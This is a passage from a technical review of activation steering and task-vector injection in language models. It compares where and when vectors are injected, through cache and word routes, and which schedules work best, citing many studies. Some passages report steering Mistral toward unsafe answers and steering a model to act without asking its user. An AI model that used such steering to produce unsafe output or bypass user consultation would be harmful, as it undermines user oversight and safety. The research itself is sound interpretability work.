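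Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate states, and that it does not condense this process into one vector. Alternatively, the vector may contain what is needed but fail to restart the process in a bare prompt. Neither explanation neatly fits all the results. Gemma's vectors did transfer the task of giving the number of letters in a word, which is also a kind of counting, though a model may have memorised the lengths of common words. In an early version of the paper, choosing the middle of five words was hard to transfer in Gemma, while the failures in Qwen3 included choosing the first of five words and translating single words into French.

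These failures make it harder to compare short and long answers. A low score at the third word of a list may mean that the vector's effect has worn off, or that the operation needed there would not have transferred even as a separate task. For example, if a Gemma vector made only for picking the middle word of five can't convey that task, losing the middle word from "first, middle and last" is weak evidence about whether the effect persists. The mixed chains are better evidence, since antonyms, capitals and companies all transferred to Gemma as separate tasks.

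### Would another kind of injection do better?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that overwriting the state at the colon may erase information the model needs for a longer task. They also repeated the experiments with function vectors, which they added to the existing state. They chose the attention heads separately for each task, using from 16 heads in the smallest models to 80 in the largest. In Qwen3, the function vectors also worked mainly at the last colon and had little effect beyond the first subtask, especially when the parts of the answer were unrelated. Overwriting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

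But the check is incomplete, because function vectors did not work in Gemma 3 at all. The group suspects that the vectors were too weak relative to Gemma's residual stream, which grows in magnitude from layer to layer, and that scaling them up might help. Da Silva and colleagues had similar trouble with Gemma 2. There is therefore no successful test of addition in the Gemma family, on which the main study relies.

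Xiong's results show that the choice of method can matter a great deal. On deleting repeated letters, Qwen3 8B reached 57 per cent with the function vector and only 9 per cent with the task vector. The averages over ten random draws of examples were 56 and 7 per cent, so a lucky prompt doesn't explain the gap. The function vector showed no such advantage in the two Llama models. Researchers also build the two kinds of vector differently, not just inject them differently, so the result doesn't prove that addition was the reason.

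A second possibility that Li and colleagues raise is that longer tasks need an intervention at several layers or tokens at once. Xiong and colleagues tested this with a method they call a task operator. For each attention head they describe the effect of the examples as

u = w u′ + b

where u is the head's output with the examples in the prompt and u′ is what it would be if the head ignored them. The number w is the share of attention that remains on everything other than the examples, and b is what the head takes from the examples themselves. For any single input this equation is exact. Xiong and colleagues average w and b over 32 prompts and then apply them, at every layer, to a prompt without examples. Unlike a fixed vector, the resulting change depends on the input, because w multiplies whatever the head is currently computing.

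When Qwen3 4B had to reverse letters, intervening at every layer but only on the fixed wording of the prompt ("Input:" and "Output:") gave a score of 8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the task vector and 44 per cent for in-context learning. Adding the generated tokens raised this only to 9 per cent. Adding the letters of the question instead raised it to 18 per cent, and adding both raised it to 39 per cent. Intervening at more layers therefore helped little by itself. Most of the gain came from changing both how the model processes the question and how it writes the answer, which an injection at a single colon cannot do directly. For conversion to upper case, intervening on the fixed wording was enough, and the score was 100 per cent whichever other tokens were included.

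For deleting repeated letters, by contrast, intervening on the generated tokens mattered more than intervening on the question, as one would expect when the model must check each letter against those it has already used. Injecting a vector at every generation step might therefore help with one kind of list and do almost nothing for another.

### From word lists to sentences

Li and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to natural language, where tasks don't divide so cleanly. Commas mark the boundaries in their lists, and in the mixed chains one answer gives almost no clue to the next. In a French sentence, earlier words guide later ones, so a vector that only started the sentence might appear to last throughout, much as a vector that starts a run of capital letters appears to last for twelve.

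Task scope does not yet predict whether one injected vector will govern a given text. Producing twelve capital letters behaves like one task, and producing an antonym followed by a company behaves like two, but researchers made this distinction after seeing the results. Translating a sentence could count as one task, or as a separate task for each word whose French equivalent the model has to find. A summary is even harder to classify, because the model has to select what to include, track what it has already covered, and keep a consistent style.

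## By what routes can an injection affect text written after it?

The word-list experiments don't show whether a model keeps writing capitals because the injected vector still affects it or because it is continuing its own pattern. A single injection can influence later text by either route, and the layer of the injection determines whether both are possible.

### Stored states, chosen words and repeated injections

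Suppose an experimenter adds a vector θ to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after layer ℓ. Each layer m computes its keys and values from the stream that leaves the layer below it. Leaving out normalisation,

key_m = K_m h_(m−1) and value_m = V_m h_(m−1)

where K_m and V_m are fixed weight matrices. Layers 1 to ℓ have already done this calculation when θ arrives, so their keys and values at that position stay as they were. From layer ℓ + 1 upwards the calculation starts from an altered stream, and later tokens can attend to the altered keys and values in the cache. This is the cache route.

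The altered stream also determines the scores for the next token. If the injection makes the model write "short" where it would have written "tall", the model then continues from text that contains "short". An injection at any layer can affect later text through this word route, but only if it changes the chosen token. Suppose the injection raises the probability of "short" from 0.6 to 0.9. Software that always picks the most probable token would have picked "short" anyway, so the injection has no effect through the word route.

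Injecting at every step adds a direct route, because the vector then acts on the position from which the model is predicting. Each injection below the last layer also alters the cached keys and values at one more position, so altered entries accumulate as the answer grows. Zhu and Zhu describe the same three influences, and prove under simplifying assumptions that altering one existing token can affect an attention head exactly as adding a prompt token would.

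An injection after the final layer leaves the cache unchanged because there are no more keys and values to compute. If it happens only once, it can influence the answer only through the first token generated.

### A four-layer example

In this example, a model with four layers reads a prompt that ends in an arrow, and the experimenter injects a vector once, at the arrow. The table lists what the injection can change when the model predicts each of the first three tokens of its answer.

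| Prediction | Injection after layer 2 | Injection after layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | layers 3 and 4 process the altered state at the arrow | the altered state goes straight to the output scores |
| Token 2 | the choice of token 1; the arrow's keys and values in layers 3 and 4 | the choice of token 1 |
| Token 3 | the choice of tokens 1 and 2; the arrow's keys and values in layers 3 and 4; token 1's key and value in layer 4 | the choice of tokens 1 and 2 |

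The last item in the middle column arises because token 1 attends to the arrow in layer 3. This changes token 1's stream after layer 3, and therefore the key and value that layer 4 computes for it. The injection's effect can pass from position to position in this way, but it moves up at least one layer each time, so in a shallow model it soon reaches the top layer. Later tokens can still attend to the arrow itself, however long the answer becomes.

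Suppose the question is "fall, everybody, intact" and the task is to give three antonyms. An injection after layer 4 may well produce "rise". But when the model predicts the second word, it is in exactly the same state as if someone had typed "rise" after the bare prompt, and it may or may not infer the task from that one antonym. With an injection after layer 2, the model can also use the altered entries at the arrow.

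Injecting θ after layer 4 at every step would not fully make up for the closed cache route. The output scores are roughly a matrix U times the final state, so each injection adds the same quantity, Uθ, to the scores (again ignoring normalisation). That could favour French words throughout an answer, but it couldn't favour "nobody" after "everybody" and "broken" after "intact", because no layers remain to combine the vector with the question.

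### Moving the injection to the input

*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) states the layer argument as a formal proposition. It holds the earlier words of the answer fixed, so that a change to the prompt's states cannot affect later predictions through those words. Under this condition, a change made after the last layer can affect only the first prediction, and only if it is made at the final prompt token. Even a one-word answer requires a second prediction, because the model has to stop after the word, and a final-layer injection cannot directly control that prediction.

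To fix this, Ding and colleagues inject before the first layer, so that the change can act through every layer. They train two vectors for each task and add them once to the embeddings of the prompt. They add one to the final token and the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:", and the other to most of the remaining prompt tokens. They add nothing to the generated tokens. They also prove that for any small change to the prompt's states at a later layer, some change at the input has the same effect on the first answer token. The proof requires a mild mathematical condition and a separate adjustment for every token of every prompt, which two shared vectors cannot provide.

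On Hendel's 18 word tasks, averaged over five language models, the two trained vectors reached 91.5 per cent accuracy. The models scored 12.5 per cent zero-shot, 90.8 with 15 examples, 75.8 with Hendel's task vectors and 48.2 with function vectors. Nearly all the answers in these tasks are a single token, so the result says little about length. Image captions are a better test, since each is a sentence. Ding and colleagues scored captions from two models that accept images by their overlap with captions written by people:

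| Model | Zero-shot | Best result with examples | Two trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 107.3 | 124.6 | 130.5 |
| Idefics2 | 80.5 | 129.5 | 134.2 |

So a change made once, to the prompt alone, can improve a whole sentence. The choice of layer and the training on labelled answers both contribute to the improvement. Methods that train adjustments inside every layer scored nearly as well, reaching up to 130.2 on LLaVA and 132.4 on Idefics2.

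In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues varied the injection layer, injecting after every fourth layer of two 32-layer models, and measured how much of the gain from input injection remained. Injecting at the input was best or tied for best on all four combinations of model and task, and the gain shrank with depth. When they injected after the last layer, two of the four scores were below zero-shot. These results agree with the proposition but don't isolate the cache route, because a late injection also leaves fewer layers to turn the vector into a good first token. Comparing the first token with later ones at each depth would separate the two causes.

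### Which layers do later tokens draw on?

The cache route can carry very little if later tokens take their task information from layers below the injection. In another experiment, on Idefics2, Ding and colleagues let the later prompt tokens attend to the altered states of the earlier ones in only four layers at a time, and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions about images. Layers 12 to 15 alone recovered 94 per cent of the gain from the altered states, layers 16 to 19 recovered 65 per cent, and layers 20 to 31 recovered almost none. For this model and task, an injection after layer 20 would change many stored keys and values, but those changes would have almost no effect.

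The useful layers may differ with the task. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) examined prompts in which a field, such as an order's status, determines the right action. The models computed the action while processing the prompt and stored it in the middle-to-late-layer keys and values of a few later tokens, such as punctuation and line breaks. Their decisions then relied on these stored conclusions, and the field itself directly contributed less than 1 per cent. This happened without any injection, so the cache route is part of how these models ordinarily use a prompt.

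An injection can also edit the cache directly. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) built vectors from pairs of prompts whose worked examples either included the reasoning or gave only the answer. After the model had processed a new question, they added the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to the stored keys and values of one prompt token, in every layer, and made no further changes. This increased the average output of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 122 tokens to 291, compared with 162 when the prompt ended in "Let's think step by step". In a smaller model, they used vectors made from particular styles of reasoning and tested 20 answers per style. The answers matched the intended style 90 to 95 per cent of the time for three styles, but only 35 and 15 per cent of the time for two others.

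These edits enter only through the cache, but the words the model then writes may do much to sustain their effect. A model that has written "Step 1:" is likely to write "Step 2:" later, whether or not its cache was edited. The same ambiguity affects a study of steering on school mathematics problems. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without steering, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's most likely first tokens were ones such as "$" and "16", which begin a bare answer. With steering, the top token became "Let", a common opening for a worked solution. Typing "Let" by hand, without steering, would show how much of the effect that word can produce.

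The direct route can be weak by itself. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used a vector meant to make a model act without first asking the user. Steering only the prompt lowered the tendency to ask by 0.64 standard deviations, and steering every token lowered it by 0.76. Steering only the generated tokens changed it by 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Besides a key-value cache, that model has a recurrent state, a running summary that it updates at each token, so the result may not hold for models that carry information forward only through the cache.

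### Changing one word and keeping the next 199

An experimenter can test whether an early change lasts through the words that follow it by holding those words fixed. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Opening* with a token instead of a vector, using three models that write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning that begins with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be longer than reasoning that begins with "To" or "First", even when the experimenters choose the first word.

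One explanation is that "Okay" leads to a chatty first paragraph, which leads to more chatty text. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the first 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens of existing reasoning, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. If the opening word mattered only through the text it led to, keeping that text should have removed the effect. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens the model generated after a 200-token opening on school mathematics problems.

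| Model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" | "To" or "First" kept | Changed to "Okay" | Changed to "Alright" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 | 48 | 510 | 496 |
| Qwen 7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 | 43 | 75 | 62 |
| Llama 8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 | 47 | 235 | 194 |

Changing a "long" opening to a "short" one cut the remaining reasoning by 49 to 71 per cent, even though the next 199 tokens were identical. With a 50-token opening, the cut was 61 to 83 per cent, so the influence weakens slowly with distance. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points after shortening, so the edits did not simply break the texts. The right-hand half of the table covers fewer problems because most of the short reasoning ended before 200 tokens.

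The size of the effect depends on the task. The same kind of change shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5 to 13 per cent on Python programming problems and by 15 to 42 per cent on logic problems.

To find where the first word still mattered, Liu and colleagues then compared the model's predictions at each position after "First" and after "Okay", keeping all the other words the same. The tenth of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69 to 82 per cent of the total difference. When they stopped the model from attending to the first word at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length between texts with the two openings shrank by 51 to 96 per cent. Blocking attention at every third position had a smaller effect, although it affected more positions.

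A word can therefore influence an answer hundreds of tokens later, both through attention and through the text it leads the model to write. This is only partly comparable to an injection, because "Okay" stays in the text, whereas an injected vector leaves the prompt's words unchanged. All three models also learned from the outputs of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so they may share an unusual sensitivity to their opening words.

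### A test for task vectors

For vectors, the equivalent experiment keeps every word the same and changes only the cache. *Latent Introspection* (2026) applies a vector while a model processes a conversation whose text is fixed, then removes the vector and asks whether the model can detect an injection. The vector can therefore affect the answer only through the cache.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) measured both routes that last after steering stops, the words already written and the cache. They had models describe two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", six times each. They added a steering vector for positive or negative feeling during the turns about one zone, then switched it off and asked the model to choose a zone. They scored the choice as the log-probability of the steered zone minus that of the other. Next they rebuilt the cache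 from the same words without steering and measured the choice again. Any effect that remains comes from the words, and the difference between the two measurements comes from the original cache.

In five of the seven models, both routes moved the choice in the direction of the steering. To check that the cache effect did not depend on words written under steering, Berg and Kaiser ran a second version in which the models wrote every passage unsteered and the vector acted only while they built the cache. The effects were similar in size. The two routes could also oppose each other. When the text about a zone was positive but Berg and Kaiser applied negative steering while rebuilding the cache, the model's preference could reverse. These experiments steered many tokens, not one, and ended in a choice between two names. They show that the two routes can be separated, but not how a task vector's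 effect would divide between them.

The corresponding test for a task vector needs two runs on the same question, one with a single injection at the final arrow and one without. The experimenter saves the prompt's cache and the generated words from each, and then combines them in all four ways:

| | Words from the run without injection | Words from the run with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache without injection | S₀₀: neither route | S₀₁: word route only |
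| Prompt cache with injection | S₁₀: cache route only | S₁₁: both routes |

Each S is the probability of the correct next word, given the corresponding cache and earlier words. The word route contributes S₀₁ − S₀₀ and the cache route contributes S₁₀ − S₀₀. The remainder, S₁₁ − S₁₀ − S₀₁ + S₀₀, is positive if the two routes reinforce each other, for example if the altered cache helps only once the answer has begun in French.

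As the four-layer example shows, this could go wrong because generated tokens have their own keys and values, which pick up traces of the injection from the arrow. The experimenter must therefore keep only the prompt's part of the cache and run the substituted words through the model from scratch. A final-layer injection is a useful check because its contribution to the cache should be exactly zero.

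Choosing the substitute words also takes care. Without the injection, a model may write a comment or a question, after which no particular next word is correct. Lists avoid this problem because the experimenter can replace "rise" with "fall" as the first item and still look for "nobody" as the second. For translations, it is easier to use Berg and Kaiser's second version, in which the experimenter supplies the same correct French words with both caches and compares the predictions for the next word.

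Xiong's strings of capitals would be a good first test case. If a model with the injected cache is given an answer that starts in lower case and it returns to capitals, that would show that the cache is still affecting its output. If it continues in lower case, and a model with a clean cache continues in capitals when its answer starts with them, that would show that the model's own earlier output was sustaining the task. Li's chain of an antonym and a company is less informative, because the company rarely appeared even when both routes were available, so there is almost no gain to attribute to either.

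## Should the vector be injected once, at every step, or with changing strength?

The early papers each chose an injection schedule without testing it against the alternatives. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) made the first direct comparison in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. Injecting the vector only at the first step almost never changed the language of an answer, while injecting it at every step usually did. However, too strong a vector ruined the text. They proposed varying the strength from token to token, and later work on other models supports the idea.

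### Four schedules on one model

The group used Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model trained to follow instructions, and tried to control three properties of its answers: language (Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese answers to English questions), safety and formality. For each property they built 30 pairs of prompts with four worked examples in each prompt. In a language pair, both prompts ask the same English questions, but only one answers them in Italian, say. At every generation step i they recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, averaged it over the prompts of each kind, and subtracted one average from the other:

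Δ_i = v̄_i⁺ − v̄_i⁻

The vector for the fifth token of an answer therefore comes from runs in which the model was about to write a fifth token. Hendel's and Todd's vectors all come from the end of the prompt, which may be a poor match for the middle of a sentence. To steer, the group gave the model a bare question and changed the output a of every head h in every layer ℓ:

a_ℓh ← a_ℓh + α_i Δ_i^(ℓ,h)

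The schedules differ only in the strength α_i. Here c is a constant and M is the number of steps.

| Schedule | Strength at step i |
|---|---|
| Start | c at the first step, 0 afterwards |
| Fixed | c at every step |
| Dim | c × (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1)) |
| Dyn | min(KL_i, 2) |

With c = 2 and 50 steps, Dim begins at 2, has fallen to about 1 by the 25th step and ends at 0. Dyn, short for Dynamic Activation Composition, sets the strength by how much steering would change the next prediction. At each step it computes the model's predictions twice, once without steering and once with steering at strength 2. It keeps the most probable tokens from each, pools them, and rescales both sets of probabilities to sum to one over the pool. Then it takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ:

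KL_i = Σ_t p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

where p is the unsteered distribution and q the steered one. Suppose the pool at the first step contains only "Two" and the Italian "Due", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 unsteered and 0.1 and 0.9 steered. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76, so Dyn injects at nearly full strength. A few Italian words later, both versions may favour the same next word, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95. The divergence is then about 0.02, and Dyn injects almost nothing.

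Automatic classifiers scored the language, safety and formality of the answers. For fluency, the group used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to the tokens of a text. Perplexity is 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty, and it rises as the text becomes less likely under the model. The group computed the steered model's perplexity, without examples in the prompt, on the answer the original model had written with examples. They then subtracted the original model's perplexity on that answer with the examples. A difference of zero means the answer is equally likely under both.

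This measures how closely steering imitates in-context learning, and only indirectly whether the steered model writes well.

### An Italian word and an English sentence

Start did poorly on every property except safety and formality, which Mistral's answers show by default. On language it had almost no success. The group's main example is the request "Name two types of desert biomes", with steering towards Italian:

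| Schedule | Strength | Beginning of the answer | Perplexity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | "Due to the arid climate, deserts are characterized by" | 26.75 |
| Fixed | 1 | "Due tipi di biomi desertici sono il deserto roccioso" | 2.57 |
| Fixed | 4 | "Deserto, il piùo, il piùo' e il più caldo?" | 5.09 |
| Dim | 1 | "Due tipi di biomi desertici sono il deserto roccioso" | 2.33 |

When given examples, the model began its answer with "Due", Italian for "two". Under Start, it also began with "Due", but then continued in English as if it had written the English word "due". This answer would have counted as a success under the first-token scoring of the 2023 papers.

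The last column shows the weakness of the fluency measure. The sentence about the arid climate is good English, but it scores far worse than the broken Italian from Fixed at strength 4. Reversing the vector with a strength of −1 produced an ordinary English sentence about deserts and raised the difference to 196,607, because a model steered away from Italian assigns an extremely low probability to an Italian answer. The paper's appendix gives slightly different numbers for the same request: 24.51 for Start, 1.13 and 3.85 for Fixed, and 1.29 for Dim. Fixed at strength 1 scores slightly better than Dim there, so this example doesn't show which of the two is better.

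It also makes Start look slightly worse than it was. "Due" is a word in both languages. When the group also steered towards French and Spanish, Start left the answers in English at strength 1 but produced whole answers in French and Spanish from 1.5 upwards. Steering towards Chinese failed at every strength shown. These are answers to one question, and the averages over all questions are poor. Still, the answers suggest that a single injection's success may depend on its strength and the word it happens to produce.

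Scalena and colleagues also don't say whether the altered keys and values from the first step stayed in the cache. If the software recomputed them without the injection, only the word "Due" could have carried the effect forward. Start would then be weaker than the single injections in Hendel's and Li's experiments.

### Formal to the point of nonsense

Under Fixed, the classifiers' scores for several properties rose as the strength increased, and so did perplexity. Safety, formality and the three Romance languages needed little strength, while Chinese, unsafe answers and informality needed more. Dim generally kept the effect with lower perplexity at the same starting strength. It worked well for language even at high starting strengths, but strong vectors for safety and formality still did considerable damage to the output.

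In one example, the model was steered towards safe answers and asked why animal rights activists consider the meat industry inhumane. At strength 4, Fixed produced a reply that began "I'm glad to hear that you're enjoying the benefits", with a perplexity difference of 207.75. The classifier correctly labelled it safe. Dim, starting at the same strength, produced a reply that first offered to help and then turned to the activists, with a difference of 5.81. Steering towards unsafe answers also made the text worse. About 20 per cent of Mistral's answers were unsafe without steering, and most were unsafe at strengths above 1. As the strength rose, the text degraded until it was incomprehensible, though it still contained unsafe vocabulary.

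Formality gives the clearest picture of over-steering, meaning steering so strongly that the text suffers. In these tests the examples show the model how to rewrite informal sentences formally, or the reverse. For "Ask if they wanna go somewhere with you", steering towards formal language gave the following:

| Condition | Beginning of the answer | Perplexity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | "Inquire as to whether they would care to accompany you." | 0 |
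| Start, strength 1 | "I would suggest asking them directly" | 12.59 |
| Fixed, strength 1 | "I would suggest that you approach the individuals in question" | 36.77 |
| Fixed, strength 4 | "Upon having having having having having having the occasion" | 1,750.77 |
| Dim, strength 4 | "Upon having having having been having the occasion" | 402.77 |
| Dyn | "It is not within the purview of this program" | 20.77 |

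The classifier labelled all these answers formal, including the two that repeat "having". Average formality scores reached their ceiling almost immediately because Mistral already writes formally, so more strength could only make the answers worse. Informality scores rose steadily with strength because Mistral does not write informally by default. But at strength 4, Fixed produced "ya kinda kinda kinda like l kinda", which the classifier labelled informal. It labelled another answer, beginning "Wanna go on a trip w me? Heck yeah!", formal. Dyn did better here with "They wanna go with ya? Let's go! Where to?"

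In all the steered answers in the table, the model replies to the sentence as a request instead of rewriting it. It does the same without steering, only less formally. A likely reason is that both prompts in a pair demonstrate rewriting, so the subtraction removes the task and leaves only the style. The high perplexities for formality may therefore come partly from the missing task rather than from bad prose. Anyone who wants the vector to carry the task itself, as Hendel's and Todd's do, has to be careful about what the contrasting examples share.

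### Why a constant push harms later text

At the first step, the answer contains no Italian yet, so the vector has to overcome the model's preference for English. Ten words later, the Italian already written is strong evidence that the next word should be Italian too. Scalena and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from steering when the earlier words already ensure the desired property.

In an invented example, the log-odds that the next word is Italian are −3 at the first step, a probability of 5 per cent. If the vector adds 4, the probability rises to 73 per cent. After ten Italian words, the log-odds might be +5 without steering, or 99.3 per cent, so adding 4 would raise the probability by less than one percentage point. But the vector also changes the scores of Italian words relative to each other. If the right word scores 2 higher than a very common Italian word, and each unit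 of steering strength reduces that lead by 0.7, the right word is still ahead by 1.3 at strength 1. At strength 4 it is behind by 0.8, so the model will probably write the common word, which makes further repetition more likely.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, a theoretical paper from 2026, analyses a simplified model of next-token prediction and finds that beyond some largest usable strength, either the probability concentrates on a few tokens or the output no longer depends on the prompt. The "having having" answer looks like the first kind of failure, and the cheerful reply about the meat industry looks like the second. The paper recommends first finding that limit, then choosing the strength below it at which the output best expresses the property without losing too much quality.

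The choice of layer also matters. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered four models from English to Chinese and found that strong injections in the later layers were especially likely to make the output repetitive, even when it was in Chinese.

Dim addresses the problem by weakening the vector during generation, on the assumption that it becomes less necessary at a steady rate. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a similar decay for multi-step reasoning and reports that it makes the text less repetitive than constant steering does. The paper's method also rescales each steered activation to its original length, which limits how much any one injection can affect the model.

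Dyn sets the steering strength by measuring how much is needed. Scalena and colleagues tested it mainly by asking for answers with two properties, such as Italian and informal, or French and unsafe. With examples in the prompt, the model adopted the language but mostly ignored the second property. All the steering schedules that kept injecting could produce both, and Dyn usually gave the best balance between the properties and perplexity. Its strength fell sharply after the first few tokens, once the model had written a few complete words in the case of language, or had begun to comply in the case of unsafe answers. It sometimes rose again at words closely tied to the property. So even Dim probably steers too strongly in the middle of an answer.

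The group computed perplexity only for questions on which the model with examples had shown both properties. Since that model mostly ignored the second property, these questions must be a small and unusual selection. Dyn also makes mistakes that don't show in its average score. When asked for five fruits in Italian, the model began with "Mangoes sono frutti tropicali deliciosi", which mixes English, Italian and something close to Spanish.

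A fading schedule also suits language and formality because every word of the answer displays them. In Li's chain of an antonym and a company, Dim would weaken the vector just when the second task requires it. Dyn could restore the strength at that point if the vector for that step carried the second task. Li's comma vectors suggest that such a vector exists, but Scalena's group didn't test such chains.

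### Tense and aspect in whole sentences

A language detector can give a good score to text that makes no sense. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a steered sentence as a success only if it also passed a test for broken output. They studied verb tense (past, present, future) and aspect, which in English distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving", "she has driven" and "she has been driving". Both often take several words to express.

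Their vectors do not come from in-context examples. They collected sentences labelled for tense and aspect and, for each category w, computed a direction from the average activation E(h_w) and the covariance of the activations:

d_w = Cov(h_w)† E(h_w) / ‖Cov(h_w)† E(h_w)‖

where † marks the pseudo-inverse. The covariance term gives less weight to directions in which sentences of the same category vary a great deal. They then added α d_w at the newest token, in one layer, at every generation step. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

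To check the result, they gave each steered sentence to the unsteered model and had a classifier identify the tense or aspect from its activations. They called a sentence degenerate if it had no verb, or if it repeated too many words or word sequences. For example, it failed if a quarter of its single words were repetitions, or a fifth of its four-word sequences. If S is the set of sentences with the intended property, D the set of degenerate ones and N the total number, the main score is

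efficacy = |S \ D| / N

When the models generated sentences freely, efficacy for tense was 94 per cent in Llama and 96 per cent in Qwen. For aspect, it was 66 per cent in Llama and 51 per cent in Qwen. In two harder tasks, the prompt contained worked examples that conflicted with the vector. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence word for word, such as "I jumped into the lake", while the vector steered it towards the future tense. In the other, it had to change a sentence's tense or aspect in a way that conflicted with the vector. Efficacy in these tasks ranged from 73 per cent, for tense in Qwen, to 18 per cent, for aspect in both models.

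These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so scores on new prompts would probably be lower. Strengths also don't transfer well between models. Llama needed values of about 5 to 25 and Qwen 100 to 250, apparently because Qwen's activations are larger. Sampling from the more probable words, instead of always taking the top one, did not reliably prevent degeneration.

Constant steering had side effects that the score doesn't measure. When Klerings and colleagues steered Llama towards the present tense and asked for a sentence in three different wordings, all three answers began "I am a 25-year-old". Without steering, two were about the sun and one was about a company policy. The steered sentences are grammatical and in the right tense, so they count as successes. Steering tense could also change aspect, and vice versa. On average, fewer than half of the outputs acquired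 the intended tense or aspect while keeping the other unchanged.

Subtracting the direction for the original tense while adding the one for the new tense lowered the average score in both models, possibly because it changed the activations too much. Removing only the part of the activation that lay along the original tense's direction did less harm.

### The word before the verb

Klerings and colleagues then varied where they injected the vector and for how long. They did this by hand, for two tenses and three sentences in each of the tasks with examples, so the results are illustrations and not success rates. In one case Llama had to repeat "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past:

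| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| Final token of the prompt | "It is snowing." |
| Last verb token in the prompt | "It is snowing." |
| All verb tokens in the prompt | "It was snowing." |
| Newest token, at every step | "It was a day" |
| The generated word "It" only | "It was snowing." |
| The generated verb only | "It is snowing." |

Steering at every step changed the tense but also removed the mention of snow. A single injection at "It" changed "is" to "was" and left the rest of the sentence alone. The timing of the injection explains most of this. An injection at "It" affects the choice of the next word, which is where the two tenses differ. At the final token of the prompt, the next word is "It" in either tense, and whatever the injection left in the cache was evidently too weak to change the verb afterwards. Injecting at the verb is too late, because the model has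 already chosen that word.

In the tense-change task, injecting at the word before the verb worked again, and steering at every step again produced faulty output ("It was a year"). Changing the verb tokens in the prompt no longer helped. Klerings and colleagues suggest that repetition mostly copies a pattern from the prompt, so a change there carries over to the output, while changing the tense takes more grammatical processing.

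Injecting at the final prompt token had no effect here, although Hendel and Todd inject their vectors there. The results are compatible because Hendel and Todd's one-word answers begin immediately after that token. In a sentence, the word that matters may come later, so injecting only at the start will sometimes miss it. Timing the injection to that word requires a way to find it, and the experimenters here found it by looking at the unsteered output.

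### Steering only where the text falls behind

Two later papers by another group automate that search for properties such as toxicity and emotion. The first, *A Coin Flip Per Token*, showed that steering only some of the tokens keeps most of the effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, keeping over three quarters of the effect required steering about 70 per cent of the tokens.

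In the second, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fixed the share of tokens to steer and varied only how to choose them. At each step they measured how far the model's activation already pointed in the desired direction. One method steers the tokens that point least that way. The other also takes the recent past into account. It computes the shortfall e_t from a target level, keeps a running average ē_t of recent shortfalls, and steers with probability

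p_t = p₀ + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where p₀ sets the overall rate and the two κ terms are constants. A long stretch of off-target text therefore attracts more steering than one stray word.

When only a small share of tokens could receive the vector, both methods shifted the text two to three times as far as choosing tokens at random did. With about half of the tokens steered, the running-average method achieved around 90 per cent of the full effect on emotions. The next table shows how ordinary answers changed when Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity. The perplexity figures are for the steered answers.

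| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repetition of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| All | 41.2 | 0.09 |
| Random half | 30.2 | 0.04 |
| Half that point least towards the target | 24.5 | 0.02 |
| Half chosen with the running average | 23.9 | 0.01 |

This is good evidence for the over-steering explanation. The last three rows have the same strength and number of injections, so the difference in quality must come from which tokens the vector changed. Constant steering may harm quality even more than these results show, because all the runs included a repetition penalty and other corrections.

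Repeated injections could also do harm if their effects accumulate. Belitsky and colleagues argue that small changes compound across layers and steps, and give this as a reason to edit the cache only once. But accumulation seems avoidable. *VERS* (2026) steers models that write out long reasoning by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in an answer, or 3 to 5 per cent of the tokens. The vector reduced expressions of doubt as effectively late in the answer as early on, and repetition fell. In a separate test on 789 answers, the altered cache entries changed later tokens very little. With injections this sparse, almost nothing accumulates through the cache, but the cache also does little to prolong each injection's effect.

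*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reaches a similar view from a different measurement. It reports that changing the state of one token barely shifted the model's internal activations at the next step, and it recommends injecting repeatedly. However, one injection can still have a large effect, because a single changed word can redirect a whole answer. Zhu and Zhu found that one steered token was often enough.

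The largest test of changing strength uses learned values. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, kept the steering directions fixed and trained a small function, or gate, to set the strength at each layer and token from the current activation h:

α = w · h + b

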